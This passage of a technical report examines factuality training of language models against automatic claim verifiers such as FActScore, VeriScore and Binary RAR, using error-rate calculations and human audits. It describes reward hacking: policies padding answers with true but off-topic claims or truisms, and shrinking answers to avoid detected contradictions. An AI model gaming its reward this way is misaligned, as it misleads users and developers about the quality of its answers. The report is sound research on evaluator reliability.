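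- Experts who checked AI-written news for *NewsBench* (2026) reached an agreement score of 0.39, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.
- *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that its AI fact-checking agents matched the reference labels for long factual answers more often than human annotators did.

These figures show that people's verdicts on claims contain some error. They do not give an error rate for the FactTune evaluators, because research reports and news are harder to check than a short biography with its Wikipedia article at hand.

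The change in style could also have biased the evaluators in the opposite direction. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive model answers were and found that assertiveness distorted people's judgments of errors. If the tuned model's more direct sentences led evaluators to overlook mistakes, its true accuracy was below 84.6% and the false-support rate was higher than calculated. If the true figure were 80%, for example, the minimum false-support rate would be 61% instead of 49%.

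### Twenty-five answers per model

The 2023 version of the paper gives no sample size for the human study. The conference version has the same results and gives the sample size as 25 answers per model. This sample is small, and FActScore gave the tuned biographies a higher score on the subset that people checked (92.1%) than on the full test set (81.2%).

Tian and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between answers, so we can only roughly estimate the chance error. If the verifier had stayed at its minimum false-support rate of 21%, with no false refutes, it would have overestimated the tuned biographies' accuracy by 3.2 points. It actually overestimated by 7.5 points, so the evidence for drift in biographies is the remaining 4.3 points, or less than one fact per biography. If the difference between FActScore and the human figure typically varies by 15 points from one answer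 to the next, the standard error for an average over 25 answers is 3 points. After allowing for similar uncertainty in the base model's figures, the 4.3 points are about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

The medical discrepancy is larger. If its error rates had stayed fixed, FActScore should have underestimated the tuned model by at least 16.2 points, but the underestimate was only 3.2. Under the same assumptions, this 13-point difference is about 2.7 standard errors. Chance is a less likely explanation here, although a change in relevance or in how people counted facts could still account for the difference.

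A human check of FactTune-MC would have helped separate the effect of training against FActScore from the effect of accuracy training in general. FactTune-MC was never trained on FActScore's verdicts, yet it scored 78.3% on FActScore in the full biography test in the 2023 version, close to FactTune-FS's 81.2%. If the gap between human and automatic scores had been the same for both models, the verifier's greater leniency would probably not be due to training against FActScore.

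### A mild form of pressure

FactTune's offline design probably limited how far the policy could exploit the verifier. A policy trained online can generate a new kind of claim that the verifier wrongly accepts, receive a reward for it, and produce more. FactTune could only reinforce patterns already present in the stored answers.

Offline training still has risks. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO and two similar methods to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on fixed sets of preferences for summarising Reddit posts. When they allowed the policy to move far from its starting point, GPT-4's quality ratings often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then declined. They attribute this to the training objective, which specifies how the probabilities of answers in the data should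 compare but only loosely constrains other answers, so the policy can move towards those.

The experiments by Rafailov and colleagues show that the outcome can depend on when training stops and how far the policy has moved by then. They used preferences about summaries and no fact-checker, so they don't show when FActScore would start to fail. Tian and colleagues had people check only the base model and the finished one, which had trained on a single round of stored answers. Their human figures therefore cannot show whether the gap between FActScore and human judgments was still changing when training ended.

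## Meta's VeriScore run: online training and off-topic true claims

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained their policy online, whereas FactTune learned from stored answers. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and scored each answer with a fast version of VeriScore as the policy produced it. In early experiments, the policy learned to raise its score by writing true statements that did not answer the question, which worked even if VeriScore judged every claim correctly.

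Meta wanted to train a reasoning model whose answers are factually correct. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers have trained them mostly on mathematics and code. On six sets of factual prompts, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had a VeriScore precision of 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B, its counterpart without this training.

### The reward, term by term

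For an answer with T claims, of which the verifier supports F, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW.

F/(T + 1) is the precision that the verifier reports, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. The logarithm rewards detail, and each further supported claim adds less than the one before. W is 1 if a language model prefers the policy's answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count, respectively. An output that does not separate its reasoning from its answer in the required format scores −1. The verifier checks only the answer.

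Adding 1 to the denominator makes the precision term favour longer answers even when λ is zero, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* points out in a smaller reproduction of this method. At 80% precision, an answer with ten claims scores 0.73 and one with forty scores 0.78. An extra claim raises the expected precision term whenever its chance of passing is higher than the current value of F/(T + 1). For example, an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 scores 0.73. Adding a date with a 60% chance of passing would lower the expected score, while adding a textbook fact that almost always passes would raise it, even if the fact has nothing to do with the question.

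Only W depends on the question. The base model sets W by writing its own answer and judging whether that or the trained model's answer is better. It is told that it "should not try to verify the correctness of any facts", so W doesn't penalize a false claim that the verifier accepts either.

### A verifier fast enough for live training

The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer because it works mostly in sequence. Chen and colleagues processed all of an answer's sentences at once, then all its claims at once, which cut the time to under five seconds. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, running on 32 Nvidia H100 chips, extracted the claims and judged them against Google results.

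Nobody has published this verifier's error rates, even on the base model's text. Song and colleagues used their human labels to test Mixtral, Claude 3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and smaller models they fine-tuned themselves. Chen and colleagues report no such test for Llama 3.3.

VeriScore also shaped the policy before the online stage began. The base model wrote ten answers to each of about 3,000 synthetic prompts, and the policy learned to imitate the one with the highest VeriScore precision. This raised average precision on the six test sets from 45.0% to 55.9%, nearly half of the final gain, but cut the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. GRPO then ran on about 4,000 other prompts, with four answers to each.

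### What each reward produced

Chen and colleagues trained separate models with different parts of the reward switched on. They scored the models' answers with the original VeriScore and had GPT-4o compare each answer with the base model's. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won. The weight μ was 0.1 in every run whose reward included relevance.

| Reward | VeriScore precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
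|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest VeriScore precision had the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that its answers contained general, correct statements that had little to do with the question, which inflated both precision and detail. Adding relevance to the precision reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. The researchers chose that version as their main model.

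Filler explains only part of the change, because the number of unsupported claims halved, and adding true claims cannot reduce that number. In a summary for lay readers, Chen and colleagues say the model learned to refrain from unsupported claims. The counts are consistent with that explanation, but also with the verifier having begun to accept more false claims.

The detail term may be less responsible for the extra supported claims than it appears from the table. When 30 of 40 claims are supported, one more supported claim adds about 0.0064 to the reward through the precision term and only 0.0003 through the detail term at λ = 0.01. Such a small bonus seems unlikely to account for eight extra supported claims per answer. The table gives one result for each reward, so some of the difference may be chance variation between runs.

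Answers also got worse without online training. Chen and colleagues trained another model with offline DPO on pairs of stored answers, chosen by precision and matched in length to within about 10%. It reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the main model, but its win rate was 37.8%. DPO had no relevance signal, so the fairer comparison is with GRPO trained on precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%. Both did worse than the base model.

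### From a lawyer to immigration law

One early model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law instead. It could have answered the question by saying that Wildes is best known for fighting John Lennon's deportation.

A policy can raise the precision term of its reward by adding true claims that are off topic. Suppose it writes 20 claims about a little-known person and only 5 pass. The precision term is 5/21, or 0.24. If it adds 20 general facts that all pass, the term rises to 25/41, or 0.61.

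This is not evidence that the verifier became less accurate. Its verdicts were right but the reward was incomplete, as with the track-width claim in the train example.

Song and colleagues chose not to include a relevance check in VeriScore. SAFE, an earlier verifier, has one, which its developers justified with the example of a model that mentions the Nile when asked about the Eiffel Tower. Song and colleagues saw no such behaviour in their experiments. They also found that SAFE's check removed 11% of 211 claims, and that 58% of the removed claims were relevant. Omitting the check was sensible for scoring models not trained against VeriScore, but once VeriScore became the reward, a model could easily raise its score by adding true but off-topic claims.

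Filler does affect the verifier's measured accuracy, and makes it look better. Take an answer with 20 true and 20 false claims, and a verifier that accepts 20% of false claims and rejects 10% of true ones. Then add 20 general truths, all of which pass:

| | Before filler | After filler |
|---|---|---|
| Reported precision | 55% | 70% |
| Correct verdicts | 85% | 90% |
| False share of accepted claims | 18.2% | 9.5% |
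| False-refute rate | 10% | 5% |
| False-support rate | 20% | 20% |

The verifier catches exactly as many false claims as before, but an audit that reported only overall agreement with human labels would show higher accuracy on the trained model's text.

### Where the relevance reward is weak

In the main model, winning the comparison with the base model's answer adds 0.1 to the reward. This is enough to discourage filler on a familiar subject. If 30 of 40 claims already pass, adding ten that are certain to pass raises the precision term by only 0.05, so the policy ends up with less reward if the additions make it lose the comparison. For the little-known person above, filler adds 0.37, so the policy ends up with more reward even if it loses every comparison.

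If this reasoning is right, filler should persist mainly on subjects the model knows little about. The results on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult, human-verified prompts, are consistent with that. The base model's precision was 22.2%, with 7.8 supported claims per answer. The main model reached 54.8%, with 20.2 supported claims, even though it had no access to search. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, reached only 22.3%. The main model's win rate on these prompts was 47.1%, the lowest of the six sets.

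Training may have drawn out knowledge that the base model left unused, or shifted the answers towards safer, more general claims. The verifier may also have accepted more false claims. The win rate makes the shift to general claims seem likely, but without human labels we can't tell how much each explanation contributed. Biographies fit the pattern less well. The base model's precision on them was almost as low, at 25.9%, yet the main model won 59.8% of comparisons and its number of supported claims rose only from 10.3 to 14.8.

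### A different mix of claims

VeriScore's accuracy on general statements is also uncertain, because they differ from the claims on which people validated it. In that study, Song and colleagues found that annotators could not settle some claims from the search results, either because the evidence left out part of the claim or because the claim was too general to check. One overly general claim was that a wooden spoon creates a small gap between the pot and the spoon. If a policy writes more claims like this, the published agreement figure applies less well to its text.

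Chen and colleagues print the model's answers to the question "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" from before and after training. The base model gets the New York hospital's founder and founding date wrong, and says that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine worked there as a psychiatrist. The trained model drops these errors and correctly dates the hospital to 1736. It also makes looser statements, such as that the hospital adapted to the city's needs and, like many others, played a critical role in the pandemic.

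One of these looser statements is hard to label. The trained model writes that Bellevue contributed significantly to developing insulin coma therapy, an old treatment for schizophrenia. Chen and colleagues count this among the details that training brought out, and describe it as "the first use of insulin coma therapy in history". But the psychiatrist Manfred Sakel developed the therapy in Europe, and doctors at Bellevue took it up later. Search results that connect the hospital with the treatment could easily lead a verifier, or a person in a hurry, to accept the claim, while the error about Quine is much easier to catch.

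We can't tell from one pair of answers how often this happens. If loosely worded errors became a larger share of the false claims, the false-support rate would rise, as in the earlier example of plain and subtle errors. We can't estimate the size of the rise from the validation figures, because the evidence contradicted so few of the claims that people checked.

### Testing with a second version of VeriScore

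To guard against fitting the policy to one verifier's quirks, Chen and colleagues used different models for training and testing:

| Step | In training | In testing |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | Llama-3.3-70B | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on GPT-4's extractions |
| Judging claims | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned on GPT-4o's verdicts |
| Comparing answers | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
| Evidence | Google results | Google results |

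Testing with a smaller verifier would expose errors specific to one model. If Llama-3.3-70B tended to accept a certain turn of phrase, the policy could learn to use it, but the smaller verifier might not accept it, and the test score would then lag behind the training reward. The test verifier's scores still rose by 23.1 points, so the policy did more than exploit the oddities of a single model. It is unclear how much of the training gain failed to carry over, because the study does not give the training verifier's scores on the test answers.

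Both versions follow the same procedure, however, and share its errors. They judge claims from search snippets without opening the pages, and neither checks whether a claim is relevant. Search results can also mislead any reader. In the study by Song and colleagues, one annotator accepted the claim that Luis Guillermo Rivera has written literary criticism because of a result about a different writer, Guillermo Sucre. A second verifier given the same result can make the same mistake. The GPT-4o comparison, which Chen and colleagues used to measure how well answers follow instructions, helps with relevance but does not check individual claims against evidence.

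Agreement between versions of VeriScore does not show that either is accurate, just as it did not for the two FActScore estimators that correlated at 0.99. The same applies to another fast version, described in *VeriFastScore* (2025), whose scores correlate with the original's at 0.80 for single responses and 0.94 for whole systems.

A rough calculation shows how much shared error it would take to cancel the gain. If the test verifier accepted 20% of the base model's false claims and rejected 10% of its true ones, the reported 45.0% corresponds to a true precision of 35.7%. For the trained model to score 68.1% with the same true precision, the verifier would have to accept 56% of its false claims, assuming it still rejected 10% of the true ones. That would be a large change, and the human check of FactTune found that most of a similar gain was real. A smaller change would still reduce the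 gain. If the verifier accepted 40% of the trained model's false claims, true precision would have risen by 20 points, compared with 33 points if it still accepted 20%.

Only human labels could settle which of these is closest, and the paper says the study has none. At $4 per response, a price Chen and colleagues call prohibitive, labeling 100 answers from the base model and 100 from the trained one would cost $800. The real cost would be higher, because the $4 estimate was for biographies and these answers cover many subjects, but labeling a sample of this size would still have cost little compared with the computing.

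### How answer length changed during training

Chen and colleagues plot the length of the model's reasoning and answers during the run. Both lengths rose sharply early in GRPO training, then levelled off and fluctuated. The researchers suggest that the model first learned to give more detail and later refined its reasoning to improve precision and relevance.

The reward and the starting point could produce the same curve. GRPO started from the imitation-trained model, whose answers contained fewer supported claims than the base model's, so it had lost detail to recover. The precision term's length bonus also shrinks quickly as the number of claims grows. At a constant 80% precision, going from 10 claims to 40 adds about 0.05 to the reward, while going from 40 to 80 adds only 0.01.

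After the early rise in length, the verifier was judging longer answers than at the start of GRPO. Its error rates may have changed then, later or not at all, since length is a poor guide to which claims an answer contains. Even after length levels off, a policy can still replace a date it might get wrong with a safer, more general claim and keep its answers the same length.

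## Binary retrieval-augmented reward: when missing evidence counts as correct

Meta's policy could raise its score with off-topic facts because every supported claim earned credit. The binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), which another group released in October 2025 in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gives no credit for individual claims. It is 1 if a judging model finds no contradiction between the whole answer and a set of retrieved web passages, and 0 otherwise. Adding a true sentence therefore can't raise the reward, and adding any sentence might reduce it to 0.

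The judge evaluates the answer as a whole instead of splitting it into claims, so it is not strictly a claim verifier. It can still make the same two kinds of error. Unlike VeriScore, it counts a statement as correct when evidence is missing.

### From stored web pages to a verdict

The developers took prompts and reference responses from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and used GPT-4.1 to select those with checkable facts. Before training, they searched Google with each reference response and stored up to ten web pages per prompt. They dropped prompts with fewer than three reliable pages.

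During training, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt. For each answer, a word-matching method called BM25 picks eight passages of up to 512 tokens each (about 3,000 words in all) from the stored pages. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, then compares the answer with those passages. The passages can differ between answers, but the stored pages stay the same for the whole run. Training may use the same prompt, with the same pages, up to four times.

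The judge's instructions list wrong dates, names, numbers, causes and attributions as errors. Omissions are not errors. Information that the passages do not mention also passes unless something in them contradicts it.

| What the evidence shows about a claim | Reward for supported claims | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|
| Supports it | Raises the score | No effect |
| Contradicts it | Lowers the score | Whole answer scores 0 |
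| Does not address it | Lowers the score | No effect |

The last row matters because evidence is often missing. Of the 320 claims that people checked for VeriScore, 135 were inconclusive and only 9 were contradicted. VeriScore should reject all 144, while a contradiction test should reject only the 9. Many of the other 135 may be true claims that the search snippets didn't cover. The contradiction test avoids wrongly rejecting those, but it also passes any false claims among the 135. Binary RAR uses full web pages, which cover more than snippets, so it probably leaves fewer claims unaddressed than this comparison suggests.

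### The possible blind spot

If the policy moves to details or subjects that the stored pages do not cover, false claims pass because nothing contradicts them. This weakness is an inference from the design, not a reported result.

Suppose a prompt asks about the history of the Erie Canal. The reference response covers the canal's construction, its opening in 1825 and its effect on New York's trade, so the stored pages cover them too. Early in training, the model answers that the canal opened in 1835, and it scores 0 because the pages contradict that date. Later, it gets the date right but describes a strike by lock-keepers in 1841. If the strike never happened, the pages probably don't mention one, and the answer scores 1 because nothing contradicts it.

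A drop in coverage changes the error rates even if the judge stays equally accurate on the claims the passages address. Suppose the passages address 80% of the claims in early answers, and the judge catches 90% of the false claims they address. It then misses 28% of all false claims. If coverage falls to 40%, it misses 64%. With a reward for supported claims, the same drop would mainly raise the false-refute rate, from at least 20% to at least 60%, and the policy would lose reward by making claims the passages don't address.

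The policy does not need to discover a trick for this to happen. As in the earlier example of plain and subtle errors, selection alone can concentrate the errors that the judge misses. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* includes a proof that the method makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free ones. The reasoning starts from the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty of strength β:

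π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the original model and r(y) is the reward for answer y. Every answer that scores 1 gains the same factor, exp(1/β), so these answers keep their relative probabilities. But an answer with an undetected error also scores 1 and gains the same factor.

Suppose that 20% of the original model's answers are fully correct, 10% contain only errors that the judge misses, and 70% contain at least one error that it catches. If training eliminates the last group, the share of answers with an error falls from 80% to 33%, but the judge now passes all of these faulty answers, up from 12.5% before training. Actual training would not eliminate the whole group.

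The same selection favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of passing, an answer with 10 claims scores 1 about 35% of the time, and an answer with 30 claims does so only about 4% of the time.

### Results on Qwen3-8B

The developers trained Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, separately with Binary RAR and with a VeriScore reward. Binary RAR training typically ran for 2,000 steps, but they stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 to limit damage to the model's general abilities.

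| Measure | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| Hallucination rate, WildHallucinations | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Wrong answers, GPQA | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |

In the first two rows, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that an automatic evaluator does not mark as supported. WildHallucinations asks about people, places and other subjects, many of them obscure. GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 compares different answers to the same general instructions, with a correction for length.

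The binary RAR policy did better than the VeriScore policy on biographies and about equally well on WildHallucinations. Its clearest advantage was on AlpacaEval, where it lost less than a point while the VeriScore policy lost 12.5 points.

Binary RAR also made the biographies much shorter. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number marked correct fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the number of unsupported claims dropped from 21.2 to 5.0. The developers conclude that the policy filtered out uncertain statements and kept known ones.

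### How far the evaluation answers the worry

Like VeriScore, the evaluator counts only supported claims as correct, so missing evidence counts against the policy. Unsupported claims fell by three-quarters, which is good evidence against a large shift toward filling biographies with details that nobody could check, since such a shift should have made unsupported claims more common.

The evaluator also uses the VeriScore reward's instructions for extracting and judging claims. If training against those instructions gave either policy an unfair advantage, the VeriScore policy probably had it, but the Binary RAR policy still scored better.

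However, the evaluator is also automatic, and its error rates may have changed with the text. The claim counts allow a rough check. If the policy only deleted claims, it removed 16.4 per biography, of which the evaluator had accepted only 0.2, or just over 1%. An evaluator with a false-support rate of 20% would have accepted about 3.3 of 16.4 false claims. So either the evaluator was unusually good at catching these errors, or the policy also added claims that the evaluator accepted. The counts don't show whether any added claims were true.

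The test prompts also differ from the training prompts. The policy had the best chance to learn which details go unchallenged during training, when its answers to the same prompts were repeatedly checked against the same stored pages. A direct test would be to collect answers to the training prompts from early and late in training, count how many claims the stored pages address, and have people check the rest.

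The GPQA results are firmer evidence that the policy became more careful, because multiple-choice answers can be graded without a claim verifier. Binary RAR rewards "I don't know" as well as a correct answer, and after training the policy declined 27.5% of the questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 48.8%, compared with 48.2% before training, so it had kept its knowledge and learned to hold back answers that were likely to be wrong. It may have done the same with claims in biographies.

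### How each reward changed the text

The developers also tried variants of both rewards, and describe a different change in the output for each.

| Reward | What earns a high score | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | A high share of supported claims | High-level truisms, and true claims that are off topic |
| VeriScore cut at 0.5 | A VeriScore above the cut-off | Still sensitive to style, with less useful answers |
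| Conflict-only VeriScore | A high share of claims that are not contradicted | True but less relevant statements |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | A high rating for the whole answer | Styles that the judge favours |
| Binary RAR with a weak KL penalty | No contradiction found | Very short, uninformative answers |

Truisms are harder to discourage than the off-topic claims in Meta's run. "Canals can make it cheaper to move goods" would pass a relevance check for a question about the Erie Canal, and the verifier is right to accept it because it is true. Like off-topic filler, truisms make the verifier's overall accuracy look better.

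The conflict-only variant comes closest to testing the blind spot, because it too passes claims that the evidence does not address. The developers expected it to reduce noise from poor searches, since all answers score the same when every retrieved page is irrelevant. Instead, the policy drifted towards less relevant statements. This drift could lead to claims that the evidence does not address, although the developers describe the statements as factually correct.

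Padding raises the score under the conflict-only variant because the score is the share of claims that are not contradicted. An answer with one contradicted claim out of ten scores 90%, and adding ten claims that are not contradicted raises that to 95%. Under Binary RAR, both versions score 0.

The 0-to-10 rating came from the same judging model as Binary RAR, so changing the scale was enough to create a new weakness. Under the instructions, a rating of 6 or 7 means the judge is moderately confident that the answer has no error, and 8 to 10 means it is highly confident. Two answers without a detectable error would get the same binary score but could be rated 6 and 9, which rewards the policy for whatever wording makes the judge more confident.

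Binary RAR can also lead to very short answers. With the KL penalty weight β at 0.001, the policy avoided contradictions by writing very little, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Raising β to 0.003 kept the answers informative. The protection against short answers therefore depends on a strong enough KL penalty, although the lay summary of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* says that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers".

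### A second group gets different results

In May 2026, *Only Say What You Know* reported new training runs with both rewards, as baselines for a different method. The researchers used GRPO in both cases, and their VeriScore reward included terms for detail and relevance, as Meta's did. They evaluated the models on five sets of prompts, using VeriScore with GPT-5. In the table, recall reflects the number of supported claims, and F1 combines recall with precision.

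| Model | Precision, average | Recall, average | F1, average | Precision, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.24 | 79.44 | 65.63 | 30.68 |
| Qwen3-8B, VeriScore reward | 60.30 | 78.04 | 65.16 | 29.68 |
| Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR | 62.68 | 76.22 | 65.76 | 29.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.90 | 67.70 | 61.51 | 41.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, VeriScore reward | 63.02 | 80.61 | 67.95 | 44.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Binary RAR | 62.61 | 81.02 | 68.10 | 44.34 |

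Binary RAR raised Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies from 23.8% to 54.2% in the original experiment, but precision fell by a percentage point in the rerun.

Grading with GPT-5 may have revealed that the first evaluator was too generous, but the two policies also seem to have behaved differently. In the rerun, recall on biographies barely changed, from 65.18 to 66.12, and precision was also flat, so the number of claims cannot have fallen by half as it did in the original. Different training prompts, a shorter run or a stronger KL penalty could each explain this, and researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method. The rerun is therefore a reason to doubt how reliably Binary RAR works, but it is weak evidence about whether the original evaluator was accurate.

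Llama-3.1-8B improved under both rewards, but almost entirely through recall. Its answers contained more supported claims at about the same precision, so they also contained more unsupported ones. On Factory-Hard, the difficult prompts that Meta also used, Binary RAR raised recall from 59.77 to 82.90 while precision fell from 58.93 to 50.83. The blind spot is probably not the main cause of the extra unsupported claims. A policy that moved to details its evidence did not cover would also produce more of them, but the VeriScore reward, which penalises such claims, produced nearly the same result, with a precision of 50.14.

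The two studies differ even more in their starting figures than in the effects of training. Before training, Meta measured a precision of 22.2% for Llama-3.1-8B on Factory-Hard, compared with 58.9% in the rerun. Some of this gap may come from the answers, because the rerun's researchers first fine-tuned Llama to reason. The rest would come from the evaluators, since Meta used a small fine-tuned Llama model to judge the claims. The 37-point gap is larger than the 33-point gain Meta reported on these prompts, so a hallucination rate from one study can't be used as a baseline for another.

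## A 300-claim human audit of five factuality-trained models

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues retrained one model with five published methods and scored every version with VeriScore. The shared base model and verifier make the versions easier to compare. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand, which neither Meta's study nor the Binary RAR study did. These labels allow a rough estimate of how often VeriScore accepts unsupported claims from models trained for factuality.

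### Five methods on one base model

Amatya and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same base model Meta used. For each method, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They then collected answers to 495 biography prompts and a set of 253 fact-seeking instructions called Alpaca-Fact.

| Model | What training rewarded | Claims per biography | VeriScore precision, biographies | VeriScore precision, Alpaca-Fact |
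|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 27.6 | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | Claims supported by a FActScore-style verifier | 23.5 | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | A high SAFE score | 27.1 | 34.3% | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, or declining to answer | 29.8 | 28.1% | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | Meta's VeriScore reward | 25.4 | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| FAITH | Correct short answers, or fitting refusals | 0.6 | 37.4% | 10.1% |

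Only FactGRPO, the name Amatya and colleagues give to Meta's method, trained on VeriScore's verdicts. FLAME and FactAlign trained on related claim verifiers.

No method clearly beat the base model. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because its answers shrank to about three words. FactGRPO made one statistically significant gain, of 0.017 on biographies, on a score that combines precision and recall and counts only relevant claims. That gain is no longer significant if full recall requires 23 supported claims instead of 20.

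FactGRPO's online training was also short, at 400 steps, about a tenth of Meta's run. In the first of two runs, the average reward rose from 0.704 over the first 80 steps to 0.718 over the last 80. The imitation stage before GRPO had already produced a precision of 35.3% on biographies, so the VeriScore reward changed the measured results very little. If it changed the text equally little, there is little reason to expect the verifier's accuracy to have changed.

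### How two people labelled the claims

The audit drew 50 claims from each of the six models, with at most one claim per answer. Of the 300 claims, 200 came from biographies and 100 from Alpaca-Fact answers. Amatya and colleagues balanced the sample between claims VeriScore had accepted and claims it had rejected, and between claims a language model had marked relevant and claims it had marked irrelevant.

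The annotators worked independently and did not see the automatic labels. For each claim, they saw the prompt, the surrounding sentences and up to ten search results, and decided whether those results supported it. They could also choose "cannot tell from evidence", which the analysis counts as unsupported, as VeriScore does. After a check found blank labels and labels that broke the rules, the first annotator revised some of them.

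Both annotators gave a support label to 261 claims, and they agreed on 203, or 78%. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.50. VeriScore matched their shared verdict on 84% of the 203 claims, with a kappa of 0.65. This excludes the 58 claims on which the annotators disagreed. VeriScore agreed with one annotator 80% of the time and with the other 75%, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

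The annotators confirmed 97% of the claims that VeriScore accepted, but only 65% of its rejections. We can reconstruct the approximate counts from the published percentages:

| VeriScore's verdict | People: supported | People: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 118 | 4 | 122 |
| Not supported | 28 | 53 | 81 |

Of the 32 errors, 28 were rejections of claims that the search results supported. Amatya and colleagues conclude that VeriScore's precision is, if anything, an underestimate.

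A check of another version of VeriScore found the opposite pattern. In *VeriFastScore*, the first author reviewed 401 claims with their evidence and labels and found an error rate of 8.5%. About three-quarters of the errors were claims wrongly marked as supported. VeriFastScore searches with whole sentences instead of single claims, which can return loosely related results. The direction of error therefore depends on how a verifier is built, and the 2026 audit's findings may not apply to the fast version that Meta used as its reward.

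### From 97% confirmed to a false-support rate

The audit's 3% is the share of accepted claims that were false, meaning that the annotators judged them unsupported by the search results. The false-support rate also depends on how many false claims the verifier rejected.

Dividing the 4 accepted false claims by all 57 false claims gives 7%, but this figure is misleading because the sample does not contain accepted and rejected claims in the same proportions as the models' answers. Medical researchers have the same problem when they biopsy most patients with an abnormal scan but few with a normal one. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and find 50 cancers, and biopsy 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find 5. The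 scan seems to catch 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. If the same proportions hold for patients who had no biopsy, there are about 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the scan catches only 57%.

The same correction works for claims. Let a be the share of all claims that VeriScore accepts, f the false share of accepted claims (4/122, or 3.3%), and g the share of rejected claims that really are unsupported (53/81, or 65.4%). Then

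s = af / (af + (1 − a)g).

Across the six models, VeriScore accepted about 42% of claims in biographies, 66% in Alpaca-Fact answers and 50% overall. For every 1,000 claims, this gives:

| Text | Accepted | False and accepted | False and rejected | False-support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 420 | 14 | 379 | 3.5% |
| Both sets together | 500 | 16 | 327 | 4.8% |
| Alpaca-Fact | 660 | 22 | 222 | 8.9% |

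The overall rate is therefore roughly 3 to 5%. The separate figures for the two sets are less certain, because they rely on f and g being the same in both. The same method gives a false-refute rate of about 26% overall.

The correction assumes that the chance of checking a case depends on the test result and not on the truth, as Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*. The audit doesn't fully meet this condition, because the 58 disputed claims dropped out and were probably harder to judge. If VeriScore accepted 20 of them, rejected 38, and was wrong about half of each group, the overall false-support rate would be about 14%.

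Balancing the sample by relevance also affects the estimate. About half of the accepted claims in the sample were marked irrelevant, compared with about 15% in the models' answers. The overall estimate would rise to about 8% if all four false supports were among the relevant claims, and fall below 2% if all four were among the irrelevant ones. FAITH's claims also made up a sixth of the sample, but only about 0.3% of all the claims.

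Even without these problems, an estimate based on four errors is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the false share of accepted claims is 0.9% to 8.2%, which corresponds to a false-support rate between about 1% and 11%. Cronin and Vickers warn about this situation with an example in which finding one missed cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans raises the scan's estimated detection rate from 77% to 87%.

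### One figure for six models

The published audit figures combine all six models, so they cannot show whether VeriScore made more errors on FactGRPO's text than on the base model's.

If all four false supports came from FactGRPO, they would make up about a fifth of its accepted claims in the consensus sample, and its false-support rate would be about 23%. The base model's estimated rate would be zero. The pooled result would be the same if the errors were spread evenly across the models.

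Separate figures for each model would not help much, because the sample contains only about 25 accepted claims per model, or about 20 after excluding disputed claims. If one of 25 were false, the 95% interval for the false share would run from 0.1% to 20%. If training had raised that share from 2% to 10%, a sample of 25 from the trained model would still contain at most one false claim about 27% of the time. Reliably detecting an increase of this size would take well over a hundred accepted claims per model.

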